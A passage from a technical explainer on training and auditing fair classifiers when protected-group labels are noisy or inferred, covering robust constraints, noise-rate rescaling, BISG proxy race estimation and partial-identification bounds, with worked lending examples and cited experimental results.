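| 4 | 90 | 10 | A | Approve |

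The lender approves half of each recorded group, so its decisions meet demographic parity for the recorded groups. But it approves 130 of the 200 true members of A (65%) and only 70 of the 200 true members of B (35%), because within each recorded group the approvals go to the neighbourhood where more members of A live. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that, more generally, predictions can be independent of the assigned group and still depend on the true one, even if a developer assigns each person to the most probable group given their features.

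*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that using inferred race in an audit mixes the groups and systematically shrinks the estimated disparities, even when most labels are correct.

Random errors in group labels can also undo fair training. *FairSplit* (2026) reports an experiment on the CelebA photographs in which a classifier trained for accuracy alone had a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points. Fair training reduced the gap to 28.3 points when 10% of the group labels were wrong, but the gap was 53.1 points when 30% were wrong. A likely reason is that random errors make the recorded groups more alike, which reduces the measured disparity and therefore any fairness penalty of fixed strength.

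### How large the hidden violation can be

Let p_j be the distribution of features and outcomes in true group j, and p̂_j the distribution in the group recorded as j. The total variation distance TV(p_j, p̂_j) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang and colleagues prove the following theorem:

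if ĝ_j(θ) ≤ 0 and TV(p_j, p̂_j) ≤ γ_j, then g_j(θ) ≤ γ_j

Here ĝ_j is the constraint function computed on the recorded group, and g_j is the same function computed on the true group. Both are averages of a quantity h over the group's members, and the theorem requires that h differ by at most 1 between any two people. Demographic parity meets this condition because h is the person's decision (1 if approved, 0 if refused) minus the overall approval rate.

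To prove the bound, we turn p̂_j into p_j by moving probability from some kinds of people to others. The amount moved equals the total variation distance between the two distributions. Each unit moved changes the average of h by at most 1, so g_j exceeds ĝ_j by at most γ_j. Since ĝ_j is at most zero, g_j is at most γ_j. No smaller bound holds in general, because the people who gain probability may all have the highest value of h and those who lose it the lowest.

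The developer cannot calculate this distance without knowing the true groups, but a lemma replaces it with something easier to estimate. Write G for a person's true group and Ĝ for the recorded one. If the recorded group j is as large as the true one, then

TV(p_j, p̂_j) ≤ P(Ĝ ≠ G | G = j)

The right-hand side is the mislabelling rate m, the share of true members of j whose label is wrong. Because the true and recorded groups are the same size, the recorded group contains one outsider for every true member it is missing. The correctly recorded members therefore make up a share 1 − m of both groups. The remaining share m consists of the missing members in the true group and the outsiders in the recorded group. When we subtract the probability of any event in one group from its probability in the other, the correctly recorded members cancel, leaving m times the difference between two probabilities,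 which is at most m.

In the neighbourhood example, 50 of the 200 true members of B are recorded in group A, so m is 25%. With a recorded approval rate of 50%, B's true rate must lie between 25% and 75%, and it is in fact 35%.

The same number of errors weakens the bound more for a small group. In the running example of 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, the earlier swap of 50 labels from each group gives a γ of 5.6% for A and 50% for B.

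The condition on group sizes is also easy to violate. Suppose each label in the same population has a 10% chance of being wrong. The recorded group B then contains 90 true members of B and 90 members of A. Model 1 approves 90% of B and 60% of A, so it approves 75% of the recorded group. That is 15 percentage points below the true rate for B, although only 10% of B's members have a wrong label. When a group's true and recorded sizes differ, the same argument holds if γ_j is the larger of the share of true members missing from the record (here 10%) and the share of recorded members who belong to another group (here 50%).

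### A constraint for every nearby distribution

The theorem limits the violation but does not prevent it. Wang and colleagues therefore require each constraint to hold for every distribution that could be the true group's:

minimise f(θ) subject to: for every group j, the average of h under p̃_j is at most 0 for every p̃_j with TV(p̃_j, p̂_j) ≤ γ_j

The true distribution p_j is one of these, so a model that meets the robust constraints also meets the true ones, apart from sampling error. Hashimoto and colleagues used a single ball around the whole population, large enough to contain any sizeable group. Here each recorded group has its own ball, which can be much smaller because the labels carry some information. The method can also enforce parity as well as a low loss.

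With a finite dataset, p̃_j is a list of weights, one for each person, that sum to 1. The recorded group's list, p̂_j, gives each of its n_j members a weight of 1/n_j and everyone else zero. The absolute differences between the two lists can add up to 2γ_j at most, because moving a share γ_j of the weight lowers some weights by γ_j in total and raises others by the same amount. p̃_j can also give weight to people recorded in other groups, since they may really belong to group j.

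The training method is projected gradient descent-ascent, which adds a third player to the Lagrangian game. The players contest the sum

f(θ) + Σ_j λ_j Σ_i p̃_j,i h_i(θ)

where p̃_j,i is person i's weight in group j and h_i is their value of h. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner changes θ by a small gradient step that lowers the sum.
2. Each multiplier λ_j changes in proportion to group j's violation under the current weights, so it rises if the constraint is violated.
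3. Each weight p̃_j,i changes by a step size times λ_j h_i, so the people who add most to the violation gain most.
4. The algorithm replaces each list of weights with the nearest list that lies inside the ball.

The algorithm updates both the multipliers and the weights to raise the sum, so the game is still zero-sum, with two players against the learner. After the last round, it returns the model with the lowest loss among those from all rounds that met the robust constraints, so the developer gets a single model rather than a random choice among several. The guarantee applies to any model that meets the constraints, but there is no proof that the algorithm will find the most accurate such model, or any at all.

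### More refusals than the classifier made

Suppose that 1,000 applicants are qualified for a loan. The lender's records put 500 of them in group A and 500 in group B, but 10% of the labels in each recorded group are wrong. A classifier approves 95% of each recorded group, so it refuses 25 people in each. With γ = 0.10, the worst distribution in the ball around recorded group B moves 10% of the weight from approved applicants to refused ones. The robust constraint must therefore allow for an approval rate as low as 85% in the true group B.

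That case is impossible, because approving 85% of B's 500 true members would mean refusing 75 of them, and the classifier refused only 50 applicants in all. The worst distribution reaches 85% by giving each refused applicant the weight of one and a half people. The definition of the ball doesn't limit how much weight one person can carry. Even if the classifier refused only one of the 1,000 applicants, the worst distribution would give that person about 10% of the group's weight, as if they were 50 people.

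The applicant counts show that B's true rate is at least 90%, which is the rate if all 50 refused applicants belonged to B. Soft group assignment uses the same records to exclude impossible cases, such as a lower rate for B.

The method also considers each group's worst case separately. It must allow for a rate of 85% in group A as well, but the two groups can't both have that rate, because the rate among all applicants is 95%.

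This conservatism can rule out every useful classifier. Suppose the developer allows each group's true positive rate to fall at most five points below the overall rate. The classifier in the example fails because 85% is ten points below 95%, even though its rates on the two recorded groups are identical. To pass, it would need a rate in each recorded group at least five points above the overall rate, which is impossible because the overall rate is an average of the two. The only exceptions are classifiers that approve every qualified applicant, because there is then no refused applicant to give more weight to, and those that approve at most 5% of them, because no group's rate can then be more than five points below the overall rate. For anything in between, the developer has to allow a gap of at least ten points.

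Wang and colleagues' constraint on true positive rates is stricter still, because the ball surrounds the whole recorded group, including unqualified applicants. If half the group is qualified, moving 10% of the group's total weight from approved to refused qualified applicants lowers the true positive rate by 20 percentage points. A developer who has a separate mislabelling rate for qualified applicants could avoid this extra strictness by drawing the ball around them alone.

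Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma's bound is loose and can make the method too conservative. They suggest estimating γ from an auxiliary dataset with both true and noisy labels, or from prior knowledge, such as census figures on how often a postcode's most common group is the wrong guess for a resident.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues doubted that this would work well, arguing that the lemma does not reflect the quality of the proxy and that the mislabelling rate is hard to bound by anything better than the groups' shares of the population. For example, if a minority is seldom the largest group in any postcode, assigning everyone to their postcode's most common group would mislabel nearly all of its members. γ would then be close to 1, and the ball would contain almost every distribution. Another reviewer asked what happens if the estimate is far off.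 If γ is too small, the true group may lie outside the ball and the guarantee no longer holds, while a γ that is too large reduces the model's accuracy for no benefit.

### Random errors and a rescaled tolerance

The robust constraint protects against the most harmful possible pattern of wrong labels. If the errors are random, a much smaller correction is enough. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, considered two groups and errors that depend only on a person's true group, not on their features, outcome or prediction. Let a be the share of recorded group A that truly belongs to B, and b the share of recorded group B that truly belongs to A. Each recorded approval rate is then a mixture of the true ones:

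- recorded rate of A = (1 − a) × true rate of A + a × true rate of B
- recorded rate of B = b × true rate of A + (1 − b) × true rate of B

Subtracting one from the other gives

recorded gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

If 10% of the labels in each recorded group are wrong, the recorded gap is 80% of the true one. A developer who wants a true gap of at most five points can therefore train on the noisy labels with a tolerance of four points. This works with any method that limits the gap between two groups, including the parity game. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the recorded gap is zero, so if the errors are random, the true gap is also zero.

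The shares a and b are measured within the recorded groups, so they can differ greatly from the probability that a given person's label is wrong. In the running example, random errors in 10% of labels mean that half of the people recorded in group B are mislabelled, but only 1.2% of those recorded in group A are. The recorded gap is then 49% of the true gap, so a tolerance of five points on the true gap becomes 2.4 points on the recorded one. For equality of opportunity, the developer needs the shares among truly positive people. If a + b = 1, the recorded gap is always zero and the labels are useless for measuring the true one. When a + b is below 1, more noise shrinks the recorded gap but not its sampling error, so the developer needs more data.

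Lamy and colleagues tested the rescaling correction on 7,918 people in the COMPAS data after flipping 15% of the race labels. A classifier trained as if the labels were true far exceeded the tolerance for demographic parity. With the correction, the classifier came close to the target and was only slightly less accurate than one trained on the correct labels. Trying to correct individual labels before training reduced accuracy much more.

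A data owner may also introduce such errors on purpose to protect people's privacy. With 15% of labels flipped, a member of group B is at most 5.7 times as likely as a non-member to have the label "B" (0.85/0.15), so the label does not prove anyone's membership. If the owner publishes the error rate, the developer can calculate the correction exactly. Otherwise the developer must estimate a and b, which several existing algorithms can do from noisy data alone. In a test on 3,738 law school records, moderate errors in these estimates made little difference.

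The formula depends on the assumption that errors are random, which the neighbourhood example violates. There a and b are both 25% and the recorded gap is zero, so the formula gives a true gap of zero, but the actual gap is 30 points. The same can happen whenever a developer infers groups from features that the classifier also uses, as many lenders would have to do. Lamy and colleagues leave to future work both errors that vary from person to person and attributes with more than two groups.

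### Denoised constraints for several groups

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to any number of groups in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*. They estimate each true group's rate from the recorded counts and constrain the estimates instead of adjusting the tolerance. The developer needs a table H of flipping probabilities, in which H_ij is the probability that a true member of group i is recorded in group j. The number of approved people recorded in group j is, on average, the sum over true groups i of H_ij times the number of approved people in i. The developer can solve these equations, one per group, for the true numbers.

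In the running example with 10% random errors, model 1 approves 135 of the 180 people recorded in B and 495 of the 820 recorded in A. The solution for B is:

- approved members of B = (0.9 × 135 − 0.1 × 495) / 0.8 = 90
- all members of B = (0.9 × 180 − 0.1 × 820) / 0.8 = 100

These counts give B's true approval rate of 90%, whereas the recorded rate is 75%. The divisor 0.8 is one minus the sum of the two flipping probabilities. Noisier labels make the divisor smaller, so dividing by it magnifies sampling errors more.

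Celis and colleagues then require the lowest estimated group rate to be at least a fraction τ of the highest, with a small relaxation δ. A τ of 0.8 corresponds to the "80% rule" that some US regulators use to flag disparities. Their method also covers rates that depend on the classifier's own decisions, such as the share of approved borrowers who default. Rescaling a tolerance does not obviously work for such rates. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting classifier has a training loss no higher than the best truly fair classifier's and a true ratio of at least τ − 3δ.

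The constants in the theorem are too large to give a useful numerical guarantee in practice. For a linear classifier with ten features, 10% random errors, δ = 0.05 and approved members of the smaller group making up a tenth of the population, the bound on the probability of failure falls below 1 only with about 400 billion people. Errors in the estimates of H reduce the guaranteed ratio further, by an amount proportional to the largest error.

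In experiments on the Adult data, Celis and colleagues flipped the recorded sex of 30% of the women and 10% of the men. The table gives accuracy and the ratio of the two sexes' positive prediction rates, where 1 means parity.

| Method | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 80% | 0.31 |
| Noisy labels treated as true | 76% | 0.68 |
| Rescaled tolerance, looser setting | 78% | 0.69 |
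| Rescaled tolerance, stricter setting | 67% | 0.85 |
| Denoised constraints, τ = 0.9 | 76% | 0.85 |

At a ratio of 0.85, denoised constraints were nine percentage points more accurate than the rescaled tolerance. The comparison somewhat favours denoised constraints, because rescaling limits the difference between rates, not their ratio. Their advantage over treating the labels as true is less certain, since the standard errors of the two ratios were 0.15 and 0.24. About 76% of people in Adult have a low income, so predicting a low income for everyone would be as accurate as the classifier with denoised constraints.

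The same problem appears in the COMPAS data with three racial groups. Denoised constraints raised the lowest group's ratio from 0.66 to 0.91, but accuracy fell from 67% to 55%, compared with about 53% for always guessing the more common outcome. Celis and colleagues write that they measured fairness on a noisy version of the test data. If this is literally true, the gaps between the true groups could be larger than the table shows.

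### AUC fairness with noisy groups

Developers often measure performance by AUC, which compares the scores of positive and negative cases, when the aim is to rank cases instead of sorting them at a fixed threshold. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted the robust constraint to AUC in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*. They calculate a separate AUC for each combination of groups, such as positive cases from group A against negative cases from group B, which gives four AUCs for two groups. The constraint prevents any of these from exceeding the overall AUC. An upper limit is enough, for the same reason as with demographic parity.

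The theorem and the lemma also hold for pairs of people. But a pair is mislabelled if either person's label is wrong, so if 10% of labels are wrong independently of each other, 19% of pairs are mislabelled, and the ball must be almost twice as large. Pairs also require many more weights, with 250,000 for each combination of groups if there are 500 positive and 500 negative cases, though the algorithm handles only a batch of cases at a time.

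Wu and colleagues estimate γ for photographs without an auxiliary dataset. They use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. If a photograph labelled "woman" matches "a photo without a woman" at least as well as "a photo of a woman", they count the label as wrong. In a dataset for detecting deepfakes (faces that software has generated or altered), this gave a γ of 0.02. Nobody can check the true group of a face that does not belong to a real person, so they tested the estimate by training detectors with five values of γ from 0.01 to 0.05. The detector trained with 0.02 gave the fairest results on test data. This supports the estimate only indirectly, because the value that works best need not equal the error rate when the bound is loose.

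In the deepfake experiments, Wu and colleagues also isolated the effect of the robust constraint. They measured the largest difference between any group's AUC and the overall AUC. Replacing ordinary constraints with robust ones reduced this difference from 0.0168 to 0.0136 on one test set and from 0.0289 to 0.0135 on another, and the overall AUC rose slightly on both.

The results on the Adult data are harder to interpret. With half of the sex labels flipped, the robust method had a largest difference of 0.0316, compared with 0.0374 and 0.0375 for two earlier fairness methods and 0.0766 for training without a fairness constraint. But if half of each sex's labels are flipped at random, the labels carry no information about sex, so the robust method's advantage cannot come from using them better. One of the earlier methods did no worse at this noise level than with 10% of labels flipped (0.0374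 against 0.0380). The robust method's advantage may come from another part of the training procedure, such as a technique that favours models whose performance changes little when their parameters change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they have no counterpart to the CLIP estimate for tables of personal data like Adult.

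## Soft group assignment

Soft group assignment gives each person a probability of belonging to each group, and allows only probabilities that fit both the decisions and the known rates of labelling error. This excludes impossible cases that a ball around a recorded group can contain, such as one in which group B has more refusals than the lender made in total. Kallus and colleagues developed the idea for auditing finished classifiers, and Wang and colleagues later used it for training.

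### Combining two datasets

An auditor often has a main dataset with decisions, true outcomes and proxies such as addresses, but no group labels. An auxiliary dataset, such as a census, contains proxies and true group labels but no decisions. Nothing links a person in one dataset to the same person in the other.

In the earlier example, a lender approved 95% of 1,000 qualified applicants, and 10% of the labels in each recorded group of 500 were wrong. The recorded group is the proxy here. For the 500 people recorded in group B, the auditor knows the totals in this table but not x, the number of refused applicants who truly belong to B.

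| | Truly in B | Truly in A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 450 − x | 25 + x | 475 |
| Refused | x | 25 − x | 25 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

Any x from 0 to 25 fits the data. A larger sample would not help, because it would only make the totals more precise. Likewise, anywhere from 0 to 25 of the refused applicants recorded in group A could truly belong to B. Group B has 500 true members, so its approval rate lies between 90% and 100%. Group A's rate is 100% if B's is 90%, and 90% if B's is 100%, so the gap could be ten points in either direction.

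Kallus and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If people with the same proxies can belong to either group and receive either decision, at least two different gaps in approval rates fit the data. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentifiable, and the range of values that fit the data is its partial identification set. Kallus and colleagues give formulas for both ends of the range when there are two groups. With more groups or extra assumptions, an auditor has to compute the set by optimisation.

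An auditor can calculate the gap exactly if the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the decision. In the earlier example with four neighbourhoods, an auditor who uses only the recorded group can tell only that B's approval rate is between 25% and 75%, the same range as the total variation bound gives. Neighbourhood is a finer proxy, and it determines the decision because the lender approved everyone in two neighbourhoods and nobody in the other two. An auditor who knows how many members of B live in each neighbourhood can therefore calculate the rate exactly, as (60 + 10)/200 = 35%.

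The auditor can also get a single value by assuming that, among people with the same proxies, decisions and outcomes are unrelated to group. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic in most cases, because a surname and an address rarely capture everything that links race to a lending decision.

### Inferring race from surname and address

In practice, auditors have usually reported a single number. The best-known way to obtain one in US finance and health care is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from census data on surnames and places:

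P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and place are unrelated. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and that 2% of all members of B and 0.5% of all members of A live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.012 for B and 0.002 for A, so a resident with that surname has an 86% probability of belonging to B.

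The CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. The method was controversial, partly because it exaggerated disparities when researchers tested it on mortgages, where applicants report their race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why this happens and when the method understates disparities instead.

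An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. Hard assignment places people in a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, and leaves out anyone whose probability does not exceed the threshold for any group. Weighting counts the resident above as 0.86 of a member of B and 0.14 of a member of A.

The table compares the two for a pair of neighbourhoods with 100 people each. The gap is A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

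In the high-income neighbourhood, 70% of residents belong to group A and 30% to group B, and in the low-income one the shares are reversed. Hard assignment therefore places everyone in the high-income neighbourhood in A and everyone in the low-income one in B. The first two policies come from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses the second.

| Lending policy | True gap | Hard assignment | Weighting |
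|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| High-income: approve 70% of A and 80% of B. Low-income: 20% of A and 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| High-income: approve 80% of A and 70% of B. Low-income: 30% of A and 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

Hard assignment exaggerates the gap under all three policies because its mistakes are related to the decisions. It counts members of B in the high-income neighbourhood as members of A, and they are the members of B most likely to get a loan. Random mistakes, like those that Lamy and colleagues correct for, would shrink the gap instead. Auditors therefore cannot assume that inferred race always biases their estimates in the same direction.

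Weighting avoids this particular mistake but ignores differences between neighbours. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a large sample,

weighted rate of group j − true rate of group j = −(average covariance) / P(G = j)

The covariance is between membership of group j and approval, among people with the same proxies. Under the second policy it is −0.021 for group A in both neighbourhoods, and half of all residents belong to A. Weighting therefore overestimates A's approval rate by 0.021/0.5, or 4.2 percentage points. It underestimates B's by the same amount, which accounts for the 8.4-point error in the gap.

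The weighted estimate is correct if neighbours from different groups have the same chance of approval, as under the first policy. Under the third policy, the lender favours members of A over their neighbours from B, and weighting understates the gap. An auditor who relies on the weighted estimate may therefore miss part of the disparity in the cases that most resemble direct discrimination.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records omit surnames, so the researchers inferred race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. Hard assignment overstated the disparities between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced the overstatement and cut the share of applicants left out from 63% to 6.5%. But Chen and colleagues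 warn against concluding that a low threshold is more reliable, because the improvement came from two errors that happened to offset each other.

### Bounds for mortgages and drug doses

Kallus and colleagues used the same mortgage records to see how much an auditor can learn without choosing a single estimate. Their main dataset was a random sample of 14,903 applications from white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander people with incomes of up to $100,000. They used county, income, or both as proxies for race.

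The bounds always contained the true disparity, but they were wide and always included zero, so an auditor could not have told which group the lenders favoured. Sampling error added little to the width, so a larger sample would hardly have helped. Using income as a proxy alongside county barely narrowed the bounds either. Kallus and colleagues also tried assuming that applicants with similar incomes have similar probabilities of belonging to each race. With income as the only proxy, this assumption was enough to show that white applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same, but not how large the difference was.

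The second study concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The correct dose varies greatly between patients. Kallus and colleagues trained an algorithm on records of 4,891 patients to recommend a high or low dose. They compared true positive rates, the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the algorithm recommended one. With genetic variants as the proxy, the bounds showed that the rate was lower for Asian patients than for the others. With patients' current medicines as a second proxy, the bounds also showed that the rate was higher for Black patients than for the rest. The comparison between white and Black patients remained unresolved.

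The second study was more conclusive because its proxies, genetic variants, predict both race and the right dose, whereas county and income are weak predictors of whether a lender approved a particular loan. A wide range is still useful for mortgages because an auditor who sees it knows not to rely on a precise estimate from the same data.

Missing group labels during training may matter less if the auditor knows the true groups when measuring the results. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* describes an audit that recommended one of five training methods for tasks based on US census data. Hiding group labels during training changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Repeating the audit with all the labels but a different random seed, and therefore a different sample, changed it in 53.8%. The audit always used the true labels to measure disparities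 and choose a method, so these figures do not show how reliable an audit based on inferred groups would be.

### The weights and their two conditions

To move from auditing to training, Wang and colleagues describe the possible group memberships with weights. The weight w(j | ŷ, y, k) is the probability that a person truly belongs to group j, given the decision ŷ, the true outcome y and the recorded group k. The weights must satisfy two conditions:

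1. For every combination of ŷ, y and k, the weights are non-negative and sum to one over the true groups j.
2. For every j and k, the sum over ŷ and y of w(j | ŷ, y, k) · P(ŷ, y | Ĝ = k) equals P(G = j | Ĝ = k).

The second condition requires the weights to average to the known share of recorded group k that truly belongs to group j. That share comes from the auxiliary dataset, and the frequencies of ŷ and y come from the main dataset.

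In the example with 1,000 applicants, everyone is qualified, so y is always positive. In the worst case for group B, all 50 refused applicants are assigned to it.

| Recorded group | Decision | Applicants | Weight on group B | Implied members of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Refused | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| B | Approved | 475 | 0.895 | 425 |
| A | Refused | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| A | Approved | 475 | 0.053 | 25 |

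The weights for recorded group B average to 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 0.90, as the second condition requires, and those for recorded group A average to 0.10. Group B then has 450 approved members out of 500, a rate of 90%, whereas the DRO constraint had to allow for 85%. If the developer allows each group's rate to be at most five points below the overall rate of 95%, the classifier fails the DRO constraint but just meets the soft-assignment constraint.

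The advantage is larger when the data also include unqualified applicants. Suppose each recorded group contains another 500 unqualified people, and the auxiliary dataset shows only that 10% of all labels in each recorded group are wrong. The errors might then fall mostly on qualified applicants. In the worst case, B has 425 qualified members and the lender approved 375 of them, a true positive rate of 88%. The worst-case rate for DRO is 75%.

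Finding the worst weights for a given classifier is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. With three true groups and three recorded ones, it has 36 weights regardless of how many people are in the data, whereas the DRO method needs a weight for every person in every group. For true positive rates, the weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so Wang and colleagues multiply out the denominator to make the constraint linear.

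The recorded groups can also be of a different kind from the true ones. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the recorded group is country of residence and the true group is language spoken at home. A developer could likewise use the four neighbourhoods as recorded groups for two true groups and benefit from the finer proxy.

### Constraints that must hold for every allowed weight

Write W(θ) for the set of weights that satisfy both conditions. The training problem is

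minimise f(θ) subject to: for every group j, g_j(θ, w) ≤ 0 for every w in W(θ)

Here g_j(θ, w) is the average of h · w(j | ŷ, y, k) over everyone, divided by P(G = j), and h is the same quantity as in the DRO constraint. If the shares from the auxiliary dataset are right, the true membership probabilities are one of the allowed sets of weights, so a classifier that meets the robust constraints also meets the constraints for the true groups, apart from sampling error.

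As under DRO, the constraint applies to each group's worst case separately, so in the example the developer has to allow for a rate of 90% in both groups.

The problem is hard to solve because the allowed weights depend on the classifier. If the learner changes θ so that the classifier refuses 100 of the people recorded in group B instead of 25, the weights in the table would average 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.895 = 0.916 instead of 0.90, which violates the second condition. In the games described so far, the opponent's options stayed the same throughout training, but here they change each time the learner changes θ. As a result, the worst-case constraint may be non-convex in θ even if g_j is convex for every fixed set of weights.

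### An ideal algorithm and its oracle

Wang and colleagues first give an algorithm that provably works, which uses a zero-sum game like the one for parity constraints. In each round, the learner plays a best response to the multipliers λ_j. The opponent then changes each multiplier in proportion to that group's worst-case violation.

To compute the best response, the algorithm moves the second condition into the objective. The opponent may now choose any weights that satisfy the first condition, which does not depend on θ. The learner sets a second group of multipliers, μ, which penalise the opponent for weights that do not average to the known shares:

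f(θ) + Σ_j λ_j [ g_j(θ, w_j) − Σ_u μ_j,u r_u(θ, w_j) ]

Each r_u measures how far the weights w_j deviate from one of the known shares, beyond a small tolerance. If the penalties can be large enough, the opponent gains nothing from deviating by more than that tolerance. Finding the best response therefore means solving a second game inside the main one. An oracle minimises the expression over θ and μ together, a gradient step on the weights increases it, and these two steps alternate for many rounds.

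The algorithm returns a randomised classifier. After T rounds of the main game, its expected loss exceeds that of the best robustly fair model by at most the error in the best responses plus a term that shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so halving that term takes 16 times as many rounds. The bound on the constraint violations has the same form. As in the parity game, the proof combines best responses with low regret and requires a cap on the multipliers. Here the cap grows like T^(1/4).

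Wang and colleagues consider this algorithm impractical. The oracle has to solve a non-convex problem exactly or almost exactly, which may be intractable. The nested games make it difficult to train on small batches, and a random mixture of classifiers is awkward to use.

### A practical algorithm without the proof

The practical algorithm replaces the inner game with two steps. It solves a linear programme to find the worst weights for the current classifier, then takes one gradient step on θ, treating those weights as fixed. It updates the multipliers as before. At the end it returns the single classifier with the lowest loss among those that met the robust constraints.

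The gradient step ignores the effect of θ on the allowed weights, so it may move θ in a poor direction. Wang and colleagues do not prove that the algorithm converges. As with DRO, the fairness guarantee still covers any classifier that meets the robust constraints, but the algorithm may fail to find one, or may find one that is less accurate than necessary. In tests, the method generally made fewer errors than DRO.

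In their experiments, Wang and colleagues trained with the hinge function, a continuous upper bound on each error count, because rates have no useful gradient. They also added slack to make the stricter constraints achievable. This could weaken the guarantee, so a developer who does the same should check the finished classifier against the actual rates and the original slack.

### One probability for each group

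A simpler approach is to estimate one set of group probabilities and treat it as correct. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, applied this to group DRO. Their method, PG-DRO, minimises the largest of these estimated group losses:

(1/ñ_g) Σ_i q_ig ℓ_i + C/√ñ_g

Here q_ig is the estimated probability that example i belongs to group g, ℓ_i is the example's loss, and ñ_g is the sum of the probabilities for group g, used in place of the group's size. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary group DRO with the correction for small groups.

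The probabilities come from a second model, which Ghosal and Li train on a small set of examples with group labels. They argue that probabilities also suit examples that do not clearly belong to one group, such as a photograph of a bird with both land and water behind it. The table shows the percentage accuracy for the worst group on new data.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
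|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All training and validation data | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| PG-DRO | All validation data | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| PG-DRO | 5% of validation data | 89.2 | 89.4 |

The differences between the first two rows are within the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that probabilities are better than correct labels. The saving in labels is clearer, since on CelebA PG-DRO needed 988 group labels to match a method that used more than 180,000.

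PG-DRO gives up the guarantee that comes from considering every allowed set of weights. In the lending example, the simplest single estimate gives everyone recorded in group B a 90% probability of belonging to B, whatever the lender decided, and everyone recorded in group A a 10% probability. These weights satisfy both conditions and imply an approval rate of 95% for each group. But the data are equally consistent with rates of 90% and 100%, and a developer who uses only the single estimate would not know this.

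Ghosal and Li have better information than the lender because their labelled examples include the photographs and correct classes as well as the groups. If the second model's probabilities were exactly right given everything that affects the loss, the covariance in Chen and colleagues' formula would be zero and the estimated group losses would be right on average. In practice the model makes mistakes, and PG-DRO's objective does not account for them. The estimates are most likely to be misleading if the second model misjudges the same examples as the classifier.

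### Constraints on many possible labellings

A developer can also choose a large number of possible labellings and require the constraints to hold on all of them, which is an intermediate option between using a single estimate and covering every allowed set of weights. *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. Wang and colleagues describe it as an extension of soft group assignment, in which the labellings come from a given model of the errors. The approach produces far more constraints than a list of groups does, so it needs a method that can enforce many at once.

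The protection depends on how the developer generates the labellings. Suppose the developer repeatedly picks 50 people at random from each recorded group in the lending example and switches their labels. On average, 25 of the 50 refused applicants would belong to group B, and nearly every labelling would give B an approval rate between 94% and 96%. Even thousands of these labellings would almost certainly miss the worst case of 90%. Labellings generated at random protect against random errors, but not against errors related to the decisions unless the error model includes that relationship.

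### When the auxiliary data describe other people

Kallus and colleagues assume that both datasets are random samples from one population. They note that the bounds also hold if the datasets contain different mixes of proxies, as long as people with the same proxies have the same probability of belonging to each group in both datasets.

Even this can fail, because a census describes all of a neighbourhood's residents, while a lender's data describe only those who applied for loans. If members of A are more likely to apply than their neighbours from B, B will make up a smaller share of the neighbourhood's applicants than of its residents.

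Suppose 90% of people recorded in group B truly belong to it in the auxiliary dataset, but only 70% do among the lender's applicants. Group B then has 400 qualified members instead of 500. If all 50 refused applicants belong to B, its approval rate is 87.5%, which is below the supposed minimum of 90%. A classifier that passed with a slack of five points could miss the true constraint by another 2.5 points.

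The experiments did not test this problem directly. Kallus and colleagues drew the main sample and estimated the race probabilities from the same records in their mortgage study, and they split one dataset at random in their warfarin study. Wang and colleagues also estimated the error rates from the data they used for training and testing, and they leave a mismatch between the two datasets to future work. Chen and colleagues did apply census figures to mortgage applicants, but their theory assumes the race probabilities are correct, so a mismatch may account for some of the bias they measured.

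A developer who doubts the shares could replace each one with a range and look for the worst case within it. If anywhere from 70% to 90% of the people recorded as B truly belong to B, the lowest possible approval rate for B is 87.5%, and the classifier would need a slack of 7.5 points to pass.

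## Fairness when deployment data differ from training data

Even with correct group labels, a classifier that met a parity constraint in training can violate it in use, because the people it is used on differ from those in the training data. *Dr. FERMI* (Baharlouei and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which fair classifiers trained to predict income in one US state were much less accurate and much less fair in other states. Models that treated groups evenly in one hospital have also failed to do so in others. Even if the population does not change, a classifier trained on a small sample can violate the constraint in use, as in the parity game.

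DRO can address both problems. The developer assumes the group labels are correct, defines a ball of distributions around the training data, and requires the classifier to be fair under every distribution in it.

### Moving people instead of reweighting them

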